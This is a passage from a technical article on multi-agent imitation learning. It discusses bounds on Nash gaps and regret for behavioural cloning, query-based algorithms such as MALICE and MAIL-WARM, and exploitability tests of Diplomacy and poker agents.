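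The formula is better for comparing problems than for planning how much data to collect. With ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and the lowest possible C of 2, guaranteeing a Nash gap of at most 1 takes about 1.8 billion recordings. Cloning may do much better in a particular game, since the proof has to hold for the worst case.

Another difficulty is that C depends on the learned policies, which the designer doesn't have before training. The May paper argues that with unlimited recordings, the best responses to the learner become the best responses to the expert. Cloning should then work well if each expert policy is the only best response to the other. But this assumes the learner also learns the right behaviour in states the expert never visits. The contest game from the October 2025 paper by Freihaut and colleagues is a counterexample, because entering the contest can be agent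 2's best response to the learner but never to the expert.

They therefore use C_max, the maximum of the coefficient over all pairs of policies the learner might end up with, which doesn't depend on the outcome of training. C_max is finite only if the recordings cover every state that a player could reach with a best response to any policy, even a poor one.

### In what sense cloning is optimal

The October paper proves a lower bound for every method that learns from fixed recordings. Let ε now stand for the Nash gap that the designer is willing to accept. For any such method, there is a game in which it needs a number of recordings of at least the order of

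C_max/ε²

To prove this, Freihaut and colleagues use two versions of the contest whose values differ by about ε. A learner needs about 1/ε² observations of the contest to tell the versions apart, and the expert enters it only about once in C_max games. If the expert never enters, C_max is infinite and no number of recordings is enough.

To reach a Nash gap of ε, cloning needs at most on the order of C_max²/ε² recordings, multiplied by factors for the length of the game and the numbers of states and actions. Freihaut and colleagues call cloning rate-optimal because, in the worst case, any method that uses only recordings needs a number of them that grows at least as fast as 1/ε². A designer who wants a Nash gap ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many recordings for cloning.

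Cloning may still be far from optimal in other respects. If C_max is 1,000, the upper bound contains a factor of a million and the lower bound a factor of a thousand. A better method could therefore need only a thousandth as many recordings at every level of accuracy and still satisfy the lower bound. The paper does not settle how the bounds should best depend on the number of states, the number of actions and the length of the game. It also notes that C_max is hard to calculate even for simple grid worlds.

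### Exact copying and small errors

Some of these difficulties disappear if the learner makes no errors. Bergerault and colleagues show that if the expert is a Nash equilibrium and visits every state, a learner with exactly the same occupancy measure is identical to the expert, and so is also a Nash equilibrium.

Even a very small average error in a cloned policy can change the other player's best response. Bergerault and colleagues construct a game in which the expert's play passes through a long chain of states before it reaches one where player 1 loses. Discounting gives this last state little weight, so a cloned policy for player 2 can be completely wrong there and still have a tiny average error. If the policy is wrong in that state, player 1 gains from reaching it, and player 1's best response becomes the opposite of the expert's action in every state. According to their formula, a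 chain of 73 states is enough to keep the average error below 0.01 when γ is 0.9.

### Dominant strategies

The danger in that game is that player 1's best response changes when player 2's policy does. A player with a dominant strategy has no such problem, because the strategy is a best response to anything the others might do. If every player's expert policy is dominant, Bergerault and colleagues prove that the Nash gap of the cloned policies, here the largest gain of any one player, is at most

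2nε/(1 − γ)²

for n players who choose independently. The error ε is again an imitation error. For each player, add up the absolute differences between the learned and the expert action probabilities, average the sum over the states the expert visits, and take the player with the largest result. In a single state, the sum can be anything from 0 to 2.

With dominant strategies, no player can do better against the learned policies than by playing her own expert policy. The most she can gain by deviating is therefore her value when she plays her expert policy against the others' learned policies, minus her value when everyone plays a learned policy. Bergerault and colleagues compare each of these values with the value of the expert. By the usual argument for cloning, the difference is at most nε/(1 − γ)² when everyone plays a learned policy, and at most (n − 1)ε/(1 − γ)² when she plays her expert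 policy, since only the other n − 1 players then use learned policies. The total, (2n − 1)ε/(1 − γ)², is slightly less than the bound.

For two players with ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.95 (about 20 steps), the bound is 1.6, while the largest possible Nash gap is again 40. Neither β nor C_max appears in the formula, so the recordings may leave out any number of states. By the same formula, the designer must keep the imitation error at or below 0.00025 to guarantee a Nash gap of at most 0.4 in this case.

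Dominance is a strong condition in games with several steps. Defection is dominant in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but not in the repeated version with the states "clean" and "broken", where an agent does better by cooperating with a partner who uses grim trigger. Grim trigger isn't dominant either, because an agent does better by defecting against a partner who always cooperates. When players can react to one another's earlier moves, an agent's best action usually depends on how the others react.

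### When best responses change only a little

Bergerault and colleagues extend the result to players whose best responses change moderately. They describe a game by a function δ. If the others' learned policies differ from their expert policies by at most ε on average, then every best response of the remaining player differs from her own expert policy by at most δ(ε). Both averages are over the states the expert visits. The Nash gap is then at most

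(2nε + δ(ε))/(1 − γ)²

With dominant strategies, δ can be zero, and the bound reduces to the earlier one. When δ is at its maximum of 2, the bound exceeds the largest possible Nash gap, 2/(1 − γ). The bound is useful only if 2nε + δ(ε) is below 2(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.95 a best response must change by less than 0.1.

Equilibria in which players randomise fail this test even when they are safe to copy. In repeated matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability and wins or loses 1 per round. If cloning produces an opponent who chooses heads 51 per cent of the time, the other player's best response is to always bet on heads, which gains her 0.02 per round, or 0.2 in total with γ = 0.9. But this moves her policy from an even mix to a single action, a distance of 1, so the bound is at least 108. A learner can therefore have a large δ and a small Nash gap.

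Entropy regularisation can make best responses change more gradually by giving players a bonus for acting randomly. A player who sees a slight advantage in heads then chooses heads slightly more often. The weight of the bonus is called the temperature.

Bergerault and colleagues tested this in a game of tag on a two-by-three grid, with γ = 0.8. One player chases the other, and they swap roles when they collide. The researchers calculated the equilibrium with a small entropy bonus, then added 400 different levels of random noise to it to imitate cloning errors. As the error grew, both δ and the Nash gap tended to increase, and the gap stayed below the bound. In a second test with 250 noisy policies, higher temperatures tended to give a lower δ.

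These conditions favour the theory because the noise changed the equilibrium by a limited amount in every state, whereas a cloned policy can be arbitrarily wrong in states that don't appear in the recordings. The bound is also loose here. Its factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 25 and the largest possible Nash gap is 10, so the bound is informative only when 4ε + δ(ε) is below 0.4. Bergerault and colleagues add that a higher temperature doesn't necessarily reduce the Nash gap in a particular game, even if it reduces δ.

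### Why the best case is hard to calculate

A designer who knows the imitation error might also want to know the lowest Nash gap compatible with it, because if even that were too high, examining the learner further would be pointless. Bergerault and colleagues define this minimum over all the game's equilibria and all policies whose occupancy measures differ from an equilibrium's by exactly the given error. They prove that computing it is PPAD-hard, even for one-shot games with two players and known payoffs.

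PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, although finding one may take extremely long. The standard example is a huge network of one-way roads in which every junction has at most one road in and one road out. Given a junction with a road out but none in, the task is to find another junction with only one road. Following the roads from the first junction always leads to one, but this could take too long for any computer. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game is one of the hardest problems in PPAD, and computer scientists believe that no fast method exists.

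Bergerault and colleagues show that a fast way to compute the lowest Nash gap would also give a fast way to find approximate equilibria. Their procedure makes one action after another very unattractive and checks each time whether the lowest gap rises. If it does, the equilibrium needs that action. Once all the necessary actions are known, linear programming gives their probabilities.

A designer can still measure the Nash gap of one particular learner despite this result. If the game is known, finding each player's best response to the others' learned policies is only a single-agent problem. The tag experiment did this for every noisy policy. In imitation learning, the usual obstacle to this is that the rewards are unknown.

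### Testing a given problem

A designer can test whether copying is likely to be enough without knowing the rewards. Games with only one state are the easiest case, because every recording shows that state and so β is 1. In the toy game with the bridge and the ring road, if a learner departs from the coin toss once in a thousand mornings, the possible gain from any deviation changes by only a few thousandths.

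With more states, the designer needs a map of the transitions or a simulator. For each recorded state and joint action, the designer replaces one agent's action with each of its alternatives, keeps the other agents' actions fixed, and lists the states that can follow. If the recordings contain all of these states, no single agent can ever lead the game to an unrecorded one, because every further deviation also starts from a recorded state. The repeated prisoner's dilemma fails this test at the first step, since a defection in the state clean leads to broken, which is unrecorded. The two-lane game fails it because agent 1 can reach an unrecorded state by playing a2 in s0.

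If a problem passes, the next check is the learner's error in each recorded state separately. The proof of the regret bound uses ε/β only to bound the largest error in any state, so a designer who measures that error directly can use the measured value in place of ε/β and multiply it by uH. In the example with main and side, 10,000 games contain about 200 steps in side, enough to notice that the learner always recommends the wrong action there.

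If the demonstrations leave out some states, copying them may still keep regret low when each agent has a dominant strategy, one that stays best however the others behave. Most drivers don't have one, because the best route depends on where everyone else goes. In that case, the designer has to find out what the expert would recommend in the missing states.

Exact states are too detailed for this test in a large system. No arrangement of a million cars occurs twice, so the designer would have to group similar states, for example by the density of traffic on each road. This grouping is safe only if the expert's recommendations depend almost entirely on those densities. One driver's detour hardly changes them, so the recordings probably include similar situations. But a delivery company that directs thousands of vans also counts as a single agent, and it could create traffic unlike any in the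 recordings.

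## Which algorithms aim at regret directly, and what do they cost?

Algorithms that aim at regret directly find the states a deviating agent could reach and train the learner on what the expert would recommend there. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one query to the expert mediator is enough to leave the learner with no regret. The designer simulates a defection, asks the mediator what it recommends next, and trains the learner to copy the answer.

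In larger games, the designer has the practical problems of finding the states that matter among a huge number of possible deviations and getting the expert's recommendation in each of those states.

### MALICE and BLADES

Tang and colleagues propose two algorithms, BLADES and MALICE, which extend the single-agent methods DAgger and ALICE. BLADES gets recommendations by querying the expert during training, while MALICE takes them from existing recordings.

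Both algorithms measure the learner's error in the states that deviations lead to. As before, ℓ(s) is the distance between learner and expert in state s. Let d_φ(s) be how often state s occurs when agent i deviates by φ_i and everyone else follows the current learner. The loss in BLADES is the average error under the worst deviation:

max over i, max over φ_i of Σ d_φ(s) · ℓ(s)

Training starts from a cloned policy and proceeds in rounds. For every agent and every deviation, the designer simulates games in which that agent deviates and the others obey the current learner. The expert then gives its recommendation in each state reached. The next learner is the policy with the lowest total loss over all rounds so far. After the last round, the designer keeps the policy that does best on data held back from training.

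The rounds are necessary because each new learner changes where a deviation leads. The no-regret updates still bring the average loss close to that of the best fixed policy. The expert's own policy would have zero loss in every round, so if the learner can represent that policy, its average loss approaches zero, and at least one round must produce a policy with a small loss.

MALICE runs a similar loop without questioning the expert. The recordings contain state s with frequency d_E(s), so MALICE multiplies the error there by a weight:

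max over i, max over φ_i of Σ d_E(s) · [ d_φ(s) / d_E(s) ] · ℓ(s)

The two d_E(s) cancel, so this is the same loss as in BLADES. But the weight is defined only if d_E(s) is positive, so MALICE needs recordings that cover every state.

In the earlier game with the states "main" and "side", the learner's cloning error is only 0.001, even though the learner is completely wrong in "side". MALICE gives "side" a weight of 950 because a deviating agent can spend 95 per cent of the game there, so the learner's loss becomes 0.95.

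### What a small loss guarantees

Suppose training brings the loss down to ε. The learner then departs from the expert with an average probability of at most ε per step, whichever deviation an agent chooses. By the same steps as in the bound for cloning, an agent earns at most εuH more by deviating from the learner than by the same deviation from the expert, where u is the recoverability number. The value gap is at most εuH as well, so

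R(σ) − R(σ_E) ≤ 2εuH

Tang and colleagues state this as a bound of order εuH for both algorithms. They also construct a game in which the regret gap is of that order, so no better bound of this form holds for all games.

In the example with main and side, εuH is 0.95 × 2 × 20 = 38, which is the difference between the 18 that agent 1 earns by deviating from the learner and the −20 it would earn by deviating from the expert. If training lowers the loss to 0.001, the regret gap is at most 0.08, whereas a cloning error of 0.001 bounded the gap only to order 40.

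MALICE's bound no longer contains the factor 1/β, but MALICE still needs a lot of data when some states are rare. Side appears in about one game in fifty, so 100 recorded games contain about two steps there, and MALICE would base 95 per cent of its loss on those two steps. The lower bound of order C_max/ε² recordings also applies to MALICE, since it covers every method that learns from fixed recordings. A simulator doesn't help, because the two games in the proof of that lower bound have the same transitions and differ only in their rewards.

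### Too many deviations to try

Both algorithms loop over all deviations, each of which fixes an action for every combination of state and recommended action. Freihaut and colleagues object that the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with two states and two actions, each agent has 2⁴ = 16 deviations. The two-lane game with ten steps has 19 states and three actions, so each agent has 3⁵⁷, or about 10²⁷. Yet the learner in that game needs the expert's recommendation in only one state, s1.

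They also object that the bound assumes the learner already has a small loss, which leaves open how many expert answers it needs to get there. Tang and colleagues call the algorithms idealised, leave practical versions to future work, and report no numerical tests.

Once the other agents' policies are fixed, finding the deviation that leads to the largest errors is a single-agent problem, with the learner's error in each state as the reward. Reinforcement learning can solve this problem without looping over every deviation. Later algorithms use this idea or replace the search with something simpler.

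### An opponent who looks for weaknesses

In May 2025, Freihaut and colleagues proposed two algorithms for two-player zero-sum games, MAIL-BRO and MURMAIL. Both assume that the expert is a Nash equilibrium, so they don't cover a mediator that correlates the players' actions.

MAIL-BRO needs a best-response oracle, which takes one player's policy and returns the opponent's best reply. In each round, player 1's current policy plays against that reply. The designer picks a state from this play at random and asks the expert what player 1 should do there. A small update then raises the probability of the expert's action in that state and lowers the others. For example, if the learner was choosing between two actions with equal probability, an update with a step size of 1 would raise the probability of the expert's action from 50 to about 73 per cent. The designer repeats these steps for player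 2's policy and takes the final policies from a round chosen at random.

MAIL-BRO needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds to bring the expected Nash gap down to ε. The proof bounds the average gap by the square root of the average squared distance between learner and expert, so the average squared distance has to fall to the order of ε². With one noisy answer per round, this average falls only as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

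The oracle is a strong assumption because computing a best reply requires the rewards, which imitation learning treats as unknown. A designer who knew the rewards and transitions of a small zero-sum game could calculate an equilibrium without an expert. Real opponents who know their own goals and try hard to beat the learner might serve as an oracle, but the guarantee requires their replies to be optimal in every round.

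MURMAIL replaces the best reply with a "maximum uncertainty response", an opponent that steers the game towards states where the learner's policy differs most from the expert's, whether or not it gains anything there. In the earlier contest with a safe and a risky action, the expert always plays safe and the learner chooses at random, so the squared distance between them is (1 − ½)² + (0 − ½)² = ½ at every step. The opponent therefore enters the contest, and the learner learns to play safe from the expert's answers there.

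The learner doesn't know the expert's policy, so it can't calculate this distance directly. MURMAIL estimates it by asking the expert for two independent actions in the same state. With μ for the learner's action probabilities, the estimate is

[1 if the two answers agree, otherwise 0] − 2μ(first answer) + Σ μ(a)²

This equals the squared distance when averaged over the expert's possible answers. In the contest, both answers are "safe", so the estimate is 1 − 2 × ½ + ½ = ½, which matches the squared distance.

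MURMAIL needs about as many rounds as MAIL-BRO, on the order of 1/ε⁴. But in each round it searches for the most revealing opponent by solving a reinforcement-learning problem that needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ expert answers, which brings the total to the order of 1/ε⁸ expert answers.

### Exploring before imitating

MAIL-WARM, which Freihaut and colleagues published in October 2025, separates exploration from imitation. The proof for cloning shows that, to make player 1's learned policy safe, the designer also needs to know how the expert plays as player 1 in every state that player 2 can bring about against it.

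During a warm-up phase, player 1 therefore follows the expert while player 2 practises reaching each state. For every combination of state and step, player 2 gets an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and learns to earn it. This takes S · H practice problems, where S is the number of states. The designer keeps the policies player 2 learned along the way. Player 2 then plays new games with policies drawn at random from this collection, while the expert again plays as player 1. These games provide recordings of the expert in unusual situations, to which the designer applies ordinary behavioural cloning. The designer then repeats the procedure with the roles reversed.

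In the new recordings, the ratio that made C_max large is at most 2SAH for every state that player 2 can reach with more than negligible probability. Here A is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, the limit is 400, even if C_max was infinite for the original recordings.

The number of practice problems MAIL-WARM solves doesn't depend on the desired accuracy, whereas MURMAIL solves new ones in every round. MAIL-WARM therefore keeps the 1/ε² rate of cloning. Freihaut and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate, even if it can query the expert. Their proof reuses the two versions of matching pennies from the lower bound for fixed recordings, but as games with a single state.

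### What the bounds amount to

The table lists how many expert answers each proof requires, ignoring constants and logarithms. H is the horizon, or 1/(1 − γ) in a discounted game. The example has ten states, two actions and H = 10.

| | MAIL-BRO | MURMAIL | MAIL-WARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a best-response oracle | yes | no | no |
| Order of expert answers | S · A² · H⁴ / ε⁴ | S⁴ · A⁵ · H¹² / ε⁸ | S³ · A³ · H⁷ / ε² |
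| Factor due to ε = 0.1 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ | 10² |
| Total in the example | 4 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10¹² |

MAIL-WARM has by far the smallest factor for accuracy, but its total is 2,000 times that of MAIL-BRO because it depends more strongly on the number of states and the horizon. In this example, MAIL-WARM's bound is lower than MAIL-BRO's only for a Nash gap below about 0.002. Without an oracle, only MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM are available, and MAIL-WARM needs far fewer answers.

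The published count for MAIL-WARM also appears to leave out the warm-up, in which the expert also has to play. The warm-up adds on the order of S⁴ · A² · H⁸ / ε expert answers, going by the paper's formula for its length. In the example, that is 4 × 10¹³, five times the number in the table. The warm-up matters less as ε shrinks, so the 1/ε² rate still holds.

Cloning can need less data than any of these methods if the recordings are good. The same kind of calculation gives about 2 × 10⁷ · C_max² recordings for the example, which is less than MAIL-WARM's total when C_max is below a few hundred.

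All of these figures are worst-case guarantees, and they are very large for such a small game. If the expert never randomises and can answer a question about any state, the learner can learn its whole policy by asking ten questions per player, or a hundred if the expert's behaviour also depends on the step. The algorithms are useful when there are too many states to list, or when the learner can only ask about states it has reached by playing.

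Freihaut and colleagues extend MAIL-WARM to games with n players and general rewards, and the number of imitated games in their bound grows as n⁴. Learning a Nash equilibrium from scratch can require an amount of data that grows exponentially with n. MAIL-WARM avoids this because the expert's answers come from an equilibrium that already exists.

### Tests in small games

Freihaut and colleagues compared MURMAIL with cloning in the game with a gate state from their impossibility proof. The game has two equilibria that follow different paths, so the researchers could improve the coverage of the recordings by mixing the two. When the recordings covered only one path, cloning failed with any amount of data, while MURMAIL kept lowering the Nash gap as it queried the expert more. With better coverage, cloning could reach a low Nash gap with fewer expert actions than MURMAIL.

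The October paper tests cloning in a simplified version of its three-state contest. Agent 1 has a safe action that always earns 1 and another that earns either 0 or −12, depending on what agent 2 does. A cloned policy that has never seen the contest picks at random, so agent 2 can enter and win 5.5 on average. Once the contest appears in the recordings, the policy learns the safe action and the Nash gap falls to 0. Freihaut and colleagues tested C_max values of 1, 2, 4 and infinity. For the finite values, it takes C_max recordings on average for the contest to appear. When C_max is infinite, the gap stays at 5.5.

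Their larger test is a race between two players to a goal in one corner of a three-by-three grid. The first to arrive gets 1 and the other gets −1. A player who tries to move into a wall or the other player stays put. The players' positions make up 72 states, and a solver calculated the equilibrium that served as the expert.

| | Cloning | MURMAIL | MAIL-WARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings of one equilibrium path | Nash gap stays constant | Nash gap falls | Nash gap falls with far fewer queries |
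| Recordings of several equilibria mixed | Nash gap stays constant at a lower level | Nash gap falls | Nash gap falls with far fewer queries |

Cloning fails here because an equilibrium player heads for the goal along a sensible path, so the recordings never include its responses to an opponent who wanders off or blocks the way. Mixing several equilibria adds more sensible paths, but few of the strange situations that an exploiting opponent could create.

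The algorithms run in these experiments differed from the versions in the theory. The researchers gave MURMAIL a larger step size and averaged 100 answers per update, because it would otherwise have learned slowly. For MAIL-WARM, they replaced the exploration method in the proof with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and ran it for only 100 iterations per practice problem. The results suggest that a small game can need far less exploration than the bounds require. The researchers also noticed that many of the 72 states cannot occur while one player follows the expert, which reduces the number of states that matter.

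### Games with too many states to list

All the bounds so far grow with the number of states, which rules out city traffic and even most board games. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) replaces the list of states with features, which are numbers that describe a state and a player's own action. A simple example is grouping traffic situations by the density of cars on each road.

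The theory requires a linear Markov game, in which d features describe each combination of state and action. When the other players follow the expert, a player's expected reward and the probability of each next state must be weighted sums of these features. The learner knows the features but not the weights. The features must also be rich enough to express the expert's policy, at least as the limit of policies that favour actions with a higher weighted sum of features.

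Under these assumptions, the recordings no longer have to include every state that a deviating player could reach. They only have to include similar ones. If φ̄ is the average feature vector after a deviation and Λ is the average of φφᵀ in the recordings, the coverage of that deviation is

√( φ̄ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ̄ )

The largest such value over all best responses replaces C_max. It is large if a deviation produces combinations of features that are rare in the recordings. If a single feature had the same value c everywhere, the expression would be √(c · c⁻² · c) = 1, the best possible coverage. But such a feature carries no information about the game, so it could satisfy the assumptions only if the next state never depended on what the players did. Good features are therefore as coarse as possible while still describing the game correctly.

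Coverage can still be poor, so the paper also gives an algorithm that queries the expert, LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC. Like MAIL-WARM, it explores against the expert first and clones afterwards, but the exploring player earns an artificial reward for unfamiliar features instead of practising how to reach each state. With one feature for each combination of state and action, this reward is 1/√(1 + N), where N is the number of earlier visits to that combination. The reward starts at 1 and falls to 0.1 after 99 visits, which encourages the player to try less familiar combinations.

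The number of expert answers is of order

H⁷ · d⁴ · B⁴ / ε²

where B limits the size of the weights. The number of states doesn't appear, and the rate in ε is still the best possible. If the features simply list every combination of state and action, d equals S · A, and the bound is worse than MAIL-WARM's. The gain comes from features that capture similarities. Even then, describing traffic with 1,000 features would put a factor of 10¹² into the bound.

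In the grid race, listing every combination takes 288 features. A description based on the players' relative positions takes 80, which lowers d⁴ by a factor of about 170. The new algorithm reduced the Nash gap with both sets of features, but faster with the smaller set. Cloning failed with both, although it fitted the recordings perfectly. But with a third set of 262 features taken from a neural network, cloning's Nash gap converged to 0. Cloning can therefore work without any questions if the features are good, but a designer can't easily tell in advance which features are good.

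For larger games, the paper offers DQN-Explore-BC, a deep-learning version that takes its features from the last layer of a network it trains during exploration. The linear theory doesn't cover it, because those features change as the network learns. In Tic-Tac-Toe, it reduced the Nash gap where deep cloning failed to.

Connect4 has too many positions to calculate the Nash gap, so the researchers measured how often the learned first player won. The first player can always force a win, and the expert was a solver that plays perfectly.

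| Opponent | DQN-Explore-BC wins | Cloning wins |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response to the learner | 21% | 0% |
| Solver with the least noise | 32% | 0% |
| Solver with medium noise | 81% | 21% |
| Solver with the most noise | 97% | 54% |

DQN-Explore-BC does much better than cloning but is far from equilibrium. As first player, it fails to win 79 per cent of its games against an opponent trained to exploit it, whereas a perfect first player would win every game.

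### Inferring the rewards instead

A designer could also try to infer the agents' rewards and then calculate an equilibrium. This approach, inverse game theory, looks for rewards under which the expert's behaviour is an equilibrium. If it finds the right ones, the designer can calculate a sensible response in an unseen state without asking what the expert would do there.

The difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with the earlier coordination game, in which each agent gets 1 if both choose a1, 2 if both choose a2, and 0 otherwise. If the expert recommends a1 to both, this is an equilibrium under the true rewards, but also under rewards that give each agent 1 for any matching pair of actions.

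If the designer infers those simpler rewards, an equilibrium calculation may return a policy in which each agent picks either action with equal probability. Neither agent can gain by deviating under the inferred rewards, but under the true rewards each earns 0.75 on average and could earn 1 by always choosing a2, so the policy has a regret of 0.25. Even rewards of zero for every outcome would explain the expert's behavior, since every policy is then an equilibrium.

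In 2023, Goktas and co-authors published a method that also requires the learned policy to produce observations close to the expert's. Tang and colleagues reply that in the two-lane game even a perfect match of observations leaves a large regret gap. They aim for a policy that matches the expert's regret under every reward function in a class, so that it doesn't matter which one is true.

Inferring rewards doesn't overcome the impossibility results for fixed recordings either. In the twin contests where the safe and the risky action swap roles, the expert stays out both times, so the same rewards fit both sets of recordings equally well. The approach is more promising when the designer knows what rewards depend on. If drivers care only about travel time and fuel, their choices on ordinary days show how they weigh the two, and the same weights apply on roads they have never used. The designer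 then has to defend that assumption instead of finding an expert to question.

### Who can answer questions about hypothetical states?

The expert in the grid, Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4 tests was a solver, which can answer in any position. Someone who has such a solver already has a good policy and needs a copy only if the solver is too slow or expensive to use. Freihaut and colleagues acknowledge that an expert who answers questions isn't always available.

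The navigation service is a more natural case. If the developers still have the old software, they can run it on invented traffic and record its recommendations. They may need millions of recommendations, but each one takes only computing time. If the old version itself learned from ordinary traffic, its recommendations in unusual situations could be poor, and the learner would copy them.

Human experts can answer far fewer questions, and what they say they would do may differ from what they would really do. MAIL-WARM and LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC partly avoid the second problem, because the expert plays against an opponent who behaves oddly instead of imagining the situation. A chess master could do this easily, but on real roads someone would have to drive badly on purpose to see how others respond, so a driving experiment would need a simulator with human drivers.

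Freihaut and colleagues also consider collecting recordings from several equilibria, which would cover more states without querying the expert, but they think such data are rarely available. If a designer has only the expert's logs, MALICE is the only one of these regret-based algorithms they can use, and its guarantee requires the logs to cover every state.

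## Do trained agents show the gap in practice?

Researchers have mostly tested imitation algorithms in games small enough that they can calculate the largest possible gain from deviating. Nobody can calculate this gain in Diplomacy, no-limit poker or Go, so researchers hold a trained agent's policy fixed and build an opponent, called an exploiter, that tries to score as highly as possible against it.

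The exploiter's gain is only a lower bound on regret, because the exploiter tries just one deviation. If an exploiter gains nothing, the agent may be safe or the exploiter may be weak.

The players' scores in these games add up to a fixed total. When copies of one policy fill every seat, their average score is therefore an equal share of that total, however well they play. This share is half the wins with two players and a seventh of the points, or 14.3 per cent, with seven. The exploiter's gain is its score minus this share. Since good and bad policies have equal average value here, researchers judge an agent's ordinary strength by its results against other players.

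Most of the agents in these studies were not copies of an expert. For the agents that were, nobody measured the expert's regret, so the regret gap remains unknown.

### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe. The first to control 18 of its 34 supply centres wins. Everyone gives orders to their armies and fleets at the same time, and players usually need temporary allies to win. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk to each other.

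Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, trained a network to imitate human players with above-average ratings in 46,148 online games. This policy, the "blueprint", played well for its time. One copy scored 20.2 per cent against six copies of DipNet, an earlier imitation program.

The researchers then put the blueprint in six seats and used reinforcement learning to train an exploiter for the seventh. The exploiter scored at least 54 per cent, which is at least 39.7 percentage points more than a seventh copy of the blueprint would score.

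On each turn, their main agent, SearchBot, uses the blueprint to list likely moves for every player. It then calculates an approximate equilibrium over those moves, assuming that everyone follows the blueprint afterwards. SearchBot scored 26.6 per cent in 116 anonymous games against people and ranked in the top 2 per cent of players on the website.

SearchBot needs at least a minute per turn, which is too slow to train an exploiter against, so Gray and colleagues trained a clone on games that SearchBot had played against itself. This comes closest to the setting of an expert and a learner, with SearchBot as the expert and its games as the recordings. Both policies have the same average value of 14.3 per cent, but an exploiter scored at least 42 per cent against six clones, a gain of at least 27.7 points.

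SearchBot's regret is unknown, but two other kinds of opponent played against it. The top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention played 35 games against six copies of each program. BRBot, another program, picks the best move for the current turn, assuming the other players follow the blueprint.

| Score of a single opponent against six copies | Blueprint | SearchBot's clone | SearchBot |
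|---|---|---|---|
| Trained exploiter | at least 54% | at least 42% | not tested |
| Expert humans | 22.5% | not tested | 5.7% |
| BRBot | 69.3% | not tested | 11.1% |

Gray and colleagues consider SearchBot almost certainly less exploitable than its clone. That is plausible, but the low scores in the last column are weak evidence for it, because the same two experts also did far worse against the blueprint than the trained exploiter did, and BRBot bases its moves on how the blueprint, not SearchBot, would play. BRBot's 69.3 per cent raises the lower bound for the blueprint to 55 points, although the blueprint chose its moves less randomly in that test than in the other two.

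The blueprint is also exploitable in ordinary positions. Gray and colleagues took positions from games without an exploiter and measured how much players could gain by changing their orders for a single turn. By this measure, the blueprint was only slightly less exploitable than a random choice among 50 candidate moves. The test doesn't show whether the blueprint copied people badly or accurately copied people who were exploitable themselves.

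Late in the game, when everyone else has to unite against a leader, SearchBot sometimes keeps attacking the players it should join. Gray and colleagues suggest that missing data may be one cause, since the recordings cover a smaller share of the possible late positions than of earlier ones. Another possible cause is that the list of moves SearchBot considers may not include the one that would prevent a loss.

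An agent can get better at ordinary play without becoming harder to exploit. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), Anthony, Eccles and colleagues improved an imitation network by repeatedly training it towards approximate best responses. One of their best agents scored 20.8 per cent against six imitators, while one imitator scored 1.1 per cent against six such agents. Yet the strongest exploiters won 48 per cent of the time against the improved agents, and the strongest exploit changed little during training. Training did reduce how much an exploiter with little knowledge of the agent could gain.

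Bakhtin and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without any human games. In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA scored 87 per cent over 26 games against top human players, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck. An exploiter that started from DORA's networks and trained to beat DORA won 90.5 per cent of its games against it, 40.5 percentage points more than the 50 per cent a copy of DORA would win. An exact equilibrium policy would have held any exploiter to 50 per cent on average over the two sides.

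DORA also shows how much a lower bound depends on the exploiter. A simpler training method produced an exploiter that won only 77 per cent, so with that method alone the researchers would have measured a gain of 27 points for the same agent.

In another test, the exploiter won 65.7 per cent of games when it could choose only from moves that DORA's own network proposed, and 90.5 per cent once it could learn to propose other moves. Much of DORA's weakness therefore seems to involve moves it rarely considers, but the test doesn't show whether those moves led to unfamiliar positions. When DORA searched for additional moves during play, the exploiter's win rate fell to 85.8 per cent.

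### Poker

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. These programs play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any number of their remaining chips. The results below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. A player who folds every hand loses 750.

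The matches among the top three programs of 2016 all ended with margins below 24. Slumbot, which came second, lost an average of 12 to the winner. Lisý and Bowling didn't test the winner, but they found that Slumbot, third-placed Act1 and two older programs would each lose more than 3,180 to an adapted opponent, which is more than four times what they would lose by folding every hand.

The adapted opponent is a method called local best response. It has access to the program's strategy and uses each bet to update the probability of every hand the program could hold. It then makes the bet with the highest expected winnings, calculated as if nobody will bet again.

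Each of these programs calculates an approximate equilibrium for a simplified game and then uses it in the full game, rather than imitating an expert. The simplified game treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bets a different amount, the program has to treat it as one of the amounts in the simplified game.

This separates mistakes in situations the program planned for from mistakes in situations it didn't. If the opponent uses only planned bet sizes, the betting never leaves the simplified game, so the opponent's winnings come from the program treating different hands as the same. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguishes every hand but plans for only four choices: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything.

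| Program | Opponent's winnings with planned bets | Opponent's winnings with 56 kinds of bet |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 4,743 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Program that distinguishes every hand | −536 | 2,403 |

(The researchers didn't know exactly which bets Slumbot and Act1 planned for. The middle column uses basic bets that such programs almost always include.)

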